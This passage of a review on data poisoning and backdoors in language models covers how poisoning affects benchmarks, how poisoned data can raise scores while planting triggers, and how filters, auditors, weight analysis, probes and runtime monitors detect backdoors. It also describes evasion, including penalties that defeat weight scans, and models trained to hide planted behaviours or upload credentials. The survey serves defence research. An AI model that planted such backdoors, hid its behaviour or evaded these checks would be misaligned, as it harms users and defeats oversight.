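| Qwen-1.5-14b | 81.9 | 58%, 38% | 63%, 45% | 31.5% | 21% |

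The attack barely worked on Phi-2, whose answers stayed about as good as the control's. The two models that learned to insert the names gave clearly less helpful and less harmless answers. In the worst case, when the attack inserted Trump's name into Qwen's answers, the judge found them more harmless than the control's on only 8% of prompts. Fu and colleagues found that stronger attacks tended to do more damage.

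The pattern is weaker within a single model. On Llama-3-8b, the Trump attack worked far better than the Tesla attack, but the helpfulness win rate fell almost as much after the Tesla attack (15 points) as after the Trump attack (17 points). The name Tesla appeared in only about 6% of answers, too few to explain a 15-point loss, so training on the poisoned pairs must have changed the answers in some other way, unless the judge was unreliable. Its verdicts on Phi-2 suggest it may have been. After the Trump attack, Phi-2 did slightly better than its control on harmlessness when each was compared with Anthropic's answers, but it won only 32% of the direct comparisons between the two. Each win rate also has a standard error of about 5 points.

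Some of the damage is unavoidable given the attacker's goal, because an answer that brings up a coffee chain for no reason is less helpful. The attacker can still limit the damage by choosing a trigger that only certain users will type.

### Why capability usually survives

The effect of poison on a benchmark depends on how often the questions set off the planted behaviour. Let $q$ be the share of questions that do, $L_{\text{on}}$ the loss of accuracy on those questions, and $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss on the rest. The poisoned model $f_p$ then trails its clean-trained control $f_c$ by

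$$C(f_c) - C(f_p) = q\,L_{\text{on}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{off}}.$$

$q$ is zero for a backdoor with an unusual trigger. It is also zero for PoisonedAlign, which has no fixed trigger, because a normal benchmark question contains only one task. $q$ is small for an untriggered shift on a narrow subject. If poisoning made Llama-3 get every question wrong on a subject that makes up 1% of MMLU, its score would fall by only 0.6 points, less than the benchmark can reliably detect. The model could therefore be useless or dangerous on that subject while its overall score looked normal.

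The second term, $L_{\text{off}}$, is usually small because the poison is a minor part of the training data and need not teach the model habits that harm its answers to other prompts. Shao and colleagues attribute the good benchmark scores to the quality of their poisoned answers, which respond properly to the second prompt. An attacker who trains on gibberish or wrong arithmetic relies on the trigger to limit the damage to prompts that contain it. Fine-tuning is also brief compared with pretraining, which supplies most of what a knowledge test measures. This is probably why fine-tuning can change which instruction a model follows while hardly affecting its knowledge.

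Capability does suffer when the poison concerns the skill a benchmark tests, as with the dangerous medical recommendations and the wrong answer keys in mathematics. It can also suffer when the poison makes up a large part of the data, as in the pretraining experiments of Halder and colleagues. Neither case helps much against attacks that need little data, because a developer could not rely on a falling benchmark score to reveal 100 poisoned examples in a large set.

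### Poisoned data that raises a benchmark score

A poisoned data set can even raise a model's benchmark scores. Developers look for data that improves their models on well-known benchmarks, and an attacker can supply it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same training data could raise a score and plant a backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B for three benchmarks: MMLU; TweetEval, which tests whether a model can classify social media posts as positive, negative or neutral; and FalseReject, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. The planted behaviours were, respectively, a fixed choice of answer, a negative label and an unjustified refusal.

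The table covers the simplest of their scenarios, in which the attacker supplies only training data and the benchmark itself is clean.

| Benchmark | Poisoned share of training data | Model | Baseline score | Score after poisoned training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5% | Qwen | 61.3% | 63.6% | 95.8% |
| MMLU | 5% | Gemma | 55.5% | 59.1% | 100% |
| TweetEval | 10% | Qwen | 56.5% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
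| TweetEval | 10% | Gemma | 52.0% | 72.6% | 100% |
| FalseReject | 2% | Qwen | 53.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| FalseReject | 2% | Gemma | 50.2% | 86.6% | 99.7% |

Scores rose in every case, presumably because at least 90% of each training set was clean and suited to the benchmark. The baseline for MMLU and TweetEval was the model without additional fine-tuning, and for FalseReject it was a model trained on an equal amount of general data. Neither baseline model was trained on the same set with the poison removed, so the results do not isolate the poison's effect, and the clean version might have raised scores further. The attacker only needs the developer to see an improvement over the current model.

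In other scenarios, the attacker controls the benchmark too. The developer may then train on its test questions, or on rewritten versions of them, to score higher. Wu and colleagues found gains of up to 53 points in these cases, and some scores reached 100%. These scores are weak evidence of ability, since the models had trained on the test. For MMLU and TweetEval, the attacker's test questions also had labels that matched the planted behaviour, so learning the backdoor raised a model's score. The attack success rate was still at least 90.3% after another language model rewrote the questions and the researchers removed any that remained too similar to the originals.

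Scores improved in all 30 combinations of benchmark, model and scenario, and the attack success rate was at least 82.3% in each. The researchers ran each combination once, on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. When they used DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, scores still rose, but the attack success rate was at most 30%. The DPO-trained models had learned to rank the poisoned answers higher but often did not write such answers to new prompts.

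Wu and colleagues did not test whether developers would adopt the data. Reputation, price and company policy also influence that choice, and a gain of 2 or 3 points on MMLU from an unknown supplier's data might not persuade them. A developer who adopts the data would find it hard to compare the resulting model with a clean-trained control, because the attacker has no reason to publish a version without the poison.

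## What finds poisoning that standard benchmarks miss?

Safety and honesty tests, like tests of general ability, can miss a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues ran four such benchmarks on their credential-stealing agents and on controls trained on clean data. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% and its control 55.3%. On XSTest, the poisoned models scored slightly better than their controls. These benchmarks average over ordinary prompts, but the agents misbehave only when the system date falls in the chosen year.

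The other three methods that Pallakonda and colleagues tried did detect the backdoor. One compares the model's weights with a control model's, one samples the model's answers with more randomness than usual, and one checks each command before it runs. These methods need different kinds of access, as do most other defences. A defender may have the training data, the finished model's weights, or only its outputs. Judging any test also requires both its detection rate, the share of poisoned cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean cases it flags by mistake.

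### Screening data: 250 items among 10 million

Suppose a data set contains $N_p$ poisoned and $N_c$ clean items, and a filter flags a share $t$ of the poisoned ones and a share $f$ of the clean ones. The proportion of flagged items that are actually poisoned is

$$\frac{t N_p}{t N_p + f N_c}.$$

If 250 of 10 million items are poisoned, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags about 100,000 clean items. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned items, only about one flagged item in 400 is poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 1,700 hours. For half of the flagged items to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0025%.

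A developer who deletes everything flagged avoids the review and loses 1% of the clean data. The detection rate then matters most. A backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so a filter that catches 90% of them forces the attacker to supply ten times as many. But deletion can do harm if the false alarms cluster in one subject. If the filter removes many correct medical answers, for example, fewer remain to contradict any false ones it misses.

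Filters that read one example at a time also miss poison that looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight attacks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service whose training data passed content moderation. Some hid harmful text in a cipher, one used number lists written by a misaligned model, and one mixed 1% harmful data into a harmless set. They had Claude Sonnet 4 audit each of these fine-tuning jobs, and five harmless ones, 20 times and assign risk scores.

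| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of harmfulness | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions, and a harmfulness test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
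| All of these, plus data summaries and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The data was the most useful single source at every false-positive rate, because the auditor could learn from it what to try on the model. For instance, after reading a few examples in cipher, the auditor could ask a harmful question in the same cipher. The attack in which 1% of the examples were poisoned and hidden among the rest was among the hardest to recognise from the data alone.

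Egler and colleagues emphasise the 56.2% detection rate, but it depends on allowing a 1% false-positive rate, which is one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless jobs. With no false alarms allowed, the same set of tools detected 6.2%. The simpler combination that caught 45.3% with no false alarms is better evidence, though five harmless models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Some harmless training also weakens safety by accident, so some apparent false alarms may be real faults.

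### Provenance, separate raters and attribution

A provenance record lists who supplied each training example, which lets a developer combine weak evidence. Suppose a filter flags half of all poisoned items and 1% of clean ones. A single flag means little, but someone who contributed 250 poisoned items would collect about 125 flags, while an honest contributor of 250 items would average 2.5. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the items over many accounts. Honest contributors who write about violence or medicine might also collect many flags. If a developer later confirms that one item is poisoned, the record also lets them remove everything else from that source.

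Rando and Tramèr suggested having one person write a prompt and another rate the answers. Shao and colleagues describe how a user who does both can write a prompt containing an injected instruction, reward the answer that obeys it, and ask for new answers to repeat the process. If someone else rates the answers and the attacker controls 1% of the raters, the attacker needs about 20,000 prompts to get 200 dishonest ratings. Honest raters would judge the other 19,800, which would train the model against the planted behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger.

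These figures come from arithmetic, not from measured detection rates. Separating the jobs does not reduce the model's capability, but it complicates data collection. It also does not stop one person from falsifying example answers for SFT, or raters from favouring a particular opinion whatever the prompt.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses attribution, which traces a bad answer back to the training examples that made it more likely. In its simplest form, attribution looks for examples whose gradients point in a similar direction to the bad answer's. This requires a gradient for every training example, which takes a lot of compute when there are 10 million. Someone must also have seen the misbehaviour first, so attribution cannot uncover a backdoor that nobody has triggered. If the defender already knows a trigger phrase, searching the data for it takes much less compute.

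### Training that tolerates false preferences

Developers can also try to limit the damage from false labels without identifying them. Yang and colleagues proposed a version of DPO for a defender who assumes an attacker has flipped at most $K$ of $N$ preference pairs. It ranks the pairs by how far a flip would move the gradient and discards the top $K$. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

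Let $s_j$ be the $j$-th largest of these shifts. The researchers prove that the gradient of the trimmed training differs from that of clean training by at most

$$\frac{K s_{K+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}{N} + \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}.$$

The first term bounds the error from discarding honest pairs, and the second bounds the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. Without a defence, $K$ flips can move the gradient by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j$, which is smaller than this bound, so the formula does not prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Whether trimming helps depends on the data and the attack, as the experiments with different kinds of flips showed.

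Trimming does some harm even without an attack, because it discards $K$ pairs whose answers differ most in the model's features. Yang and colleagues measure this harm as distance from a clean-trained model, not as lost benchmark points. They worked with log-linear and small nonlinear models, so the effect on a chat model's capability is unknown.

Researchers often test such methods with far more corrupted data than a backdoor needs. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the pairs in their main stress test, and *TPO* (2026) flipped 10% to 40% on a small benchmark about emotions. A backdoor may need less than 1%, concentrated on prompts with the trigger. On *PoisonBench*, the noise-tolerant rDPO resisted a backdoor barely better than ordinary DPO. *SAFER* (2025) takes a more targeted approach. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that a reward model associates with safety, then identifies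 the preference pairs that affect those features most.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data. Scanning the files for malware will not reveal the poisoning either, because a poisoned model contains a learned response to a trigger, not a malicious program, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

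Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find triggers. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Many of these resemble training examples and include the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and puts each before ordinary questions. It looks for phrases that the model processes almost independently of the question, that make its output less varied, and that make its usual answer unlikely. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

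The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The 41 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but all had the same trigger and the same planted sentence, so the 88% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scanner would find other backdoors. The scanner needs no further training and leaves the model's capability unchanged.

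The share of poisoned data was also high, at half of about 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence and half of about 7,000 for the insecure code. A model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 100,000 might memorise less of them, which would leave the scanner less to extract. Partial triggers often activated these backdoors, which helps the scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

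A trigger that depends on meaning rather than fixed wording is harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the planted behaviour, tried to infer such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close in meaning to the triggers of two published backdoors, but none activated the backdoors. Such phrases could still help an investigator narrow the search.

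### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the difference between a suspect model's weights and those of its trusted base model. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly this difference acts on the token, giving a raw score $s_v$. Raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with its mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ across several clean fine-tunes:

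$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

The poisoned examples taught the models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever a trigger phrase came first. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of roughly 350 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A related detection test flagged none of 6 clean models.

Khilar also found ways to defeat the method. When the attacker added a training penalty to keep this score low, the method failed at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change. Another attack did not train the layers that the method examines and filled them with noise instead. Both attacks require control over training, which someone who only contributes data does not have. The 14 successes are therefore more relevant to data poisoning than these failures.

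Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even from the weights. Khilar notes that these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, and cites Kaneko's argument that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from poisoned data.

Model size is a more serious limitation. In a study Khilar cites, a classifier that detects poisoned models from their weights separated them perfectly from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

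A defender who can train a clean control has a simpler comparison to make. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far each model's weights moved from the base model, using the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. The poisoned model moved 2.2 times as far as its control at 4 billion parameters and 1.5 times as far at 8 billion, and the difference remained when they matched the number of training steps. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved more than four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single threshold works for both sizes. They had only one control per size, so the test's false-positive rate can't be estimated.

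Such a control also requires the suspect model's training recipe. A developer knows its own recipe but may not know which of its data is clean. It could leave out one supplier's data at a time and compare the resulting models, which takes one training run per supplier. Training on the suspect batch alone takes less compute, but it can miss poison that works only when mixed with other data.

### Probes on internal activations

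A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations while it answers. A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by fixed weights $w$ and raises an alarm when $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger.

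The probes' AUROC of 99% is impressive, but the sleeper agents had learned their backdoors from large amounts of poisoned data. A probe also has to run on every query, and it can detect the backdoor only when the trigger appears. Nor can we infer from the AUROC what the detection rate would be at a false-positive rate low enough for millions of queries.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Sparse-autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. The features that detected a trigger did not always control the response to it, so switching off those features may not stop the backdoor.

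### BEAT and BAIT on models with no fixed trigger

Some tests need only the model's outputs. Shao and colleagues tried two of them, BEAT and BAIT, on Llama-3 models poisoned with PoisonedAlign at their usual 10% dose.

BEAT checks each incoming prompt by joining it to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the prompt sharply changes the model's response to that request, it may contain a trigger. Shao and colleagues treated the separator before the injected instruction as the trigger. The table shows BEAT's detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, with harmful requests from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct collections.

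| Form of the injection | Poisoned with DPO | Poisoned with SFT | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separator | 16%, 12% | 0%, 0% | 19%, 13% |
| Line break | 24%, 21% | 1%, 1% | 19%, 19% |
| Request to disregard earlier text | 58%, 82% | 0%, 0% | 10%, 16% |
| Fake answer to the first task | 73%, 75% | 5%, 4% | 33%, 45% |
| Combination of these | 98%, 100% | 25%, 18% | 81%, 68% |

BEAT detected between 12% and 100% of the injections on the DPO model, depending on their form. It also flagged up to 81% of the injections on the original, unpoisoned model. It therefore detects prompts that weaken refusals, whether or not the model has been poisoned. SFT poisoning made these injections harder to detect than on the original model. BEAT adds about 0.2 seconds to each query, and a 5% false-positive rate would mean 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts.

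BAIT looks for a fixed output that an attacker may have planted. It starts an answer with each possible first token and checks whether the model continues the same way regardless of the prompt. A model that scores above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as backdoored. After DPO, the clean-trained control scored 0.9802 and the poisoned model 0.9798. After SFT, the control scored 0.9457 and the poisoned model 0.9458. Because BAIT flagged both controls, its flagging of both poisoned models is no evidence that it works here.

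This attack plants no fixed output for BAIT to find. BAIT did better when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their fixed-sentence backdoors, with detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Another output-based detector compares the meaning of a model's answers with a safe baseline and tests the model on questions with known answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that this detector reached 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on a published sleeper agent. If half of the test cases were poisoned, the detector missed 15% of them.

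### Questioning a model about unknown behaviour

An auditor who does not know what to look for can miss even a behaviour shift that needs no trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They planted the behaviour using either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 demonstrations of it mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, then trained the models not to admit to it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

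An investigator with ten guesses and only ordinary chat made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of the audits. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a second model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. It worked best on models trained on documents, where the rate reached 87%. Tools that read or altered internal activations were less useful overall, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these results don't measure false positives, and an investigator with ten guesses might well accuse a clean model.

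Sampling can also expose a backdoor without its trigger. A model's temperature sets how random its choice of words is. Pallakonda and colleagues raised it to 2.0, far above normal, and gave their agents ordinary requests dated outside the trigger year. The poisoned agents issued the malicious command 2% to 4% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% under normal settings. The clean-trained controls never issued it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. But the researchers already knew which command to look for, and a real defender would need some other way to recognise it. Half of the training data was poisoned (3,181 of 6,362 examples), and agents trained on less poisoned data might issue the command less often without the trigger.

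### Checking what an agent does

A runtime monitor inspects each command just before the agent runs it, so it does not have to find the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built one with two stages. A small classifier first rates the command as safe, doubtful or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the command is critical, a language model then uses the conversation behind it to assess whether the user's request justified it.

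| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The test covered 10,007 commands from the conversations used to train the poisoned agents. The legitimate commands varied widely, so the false-positive rates are informative. But every malicious command was the same upload of credentials, so the 100% detection rate shows only that the monitor recognised this one attack in many contexts. The smallest judge labelled as safe two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged.

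At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that issues 50 legitimate commands has a 58% chance of at least one interruption, assuming false alarms occur independently. The monitor needs no access to the weights or the training data and leaves the model's capability unchanged. However, it protects only against harm that takes the form of a command, so it would not detect a model that gives false medical advice or praises a product in conversation.
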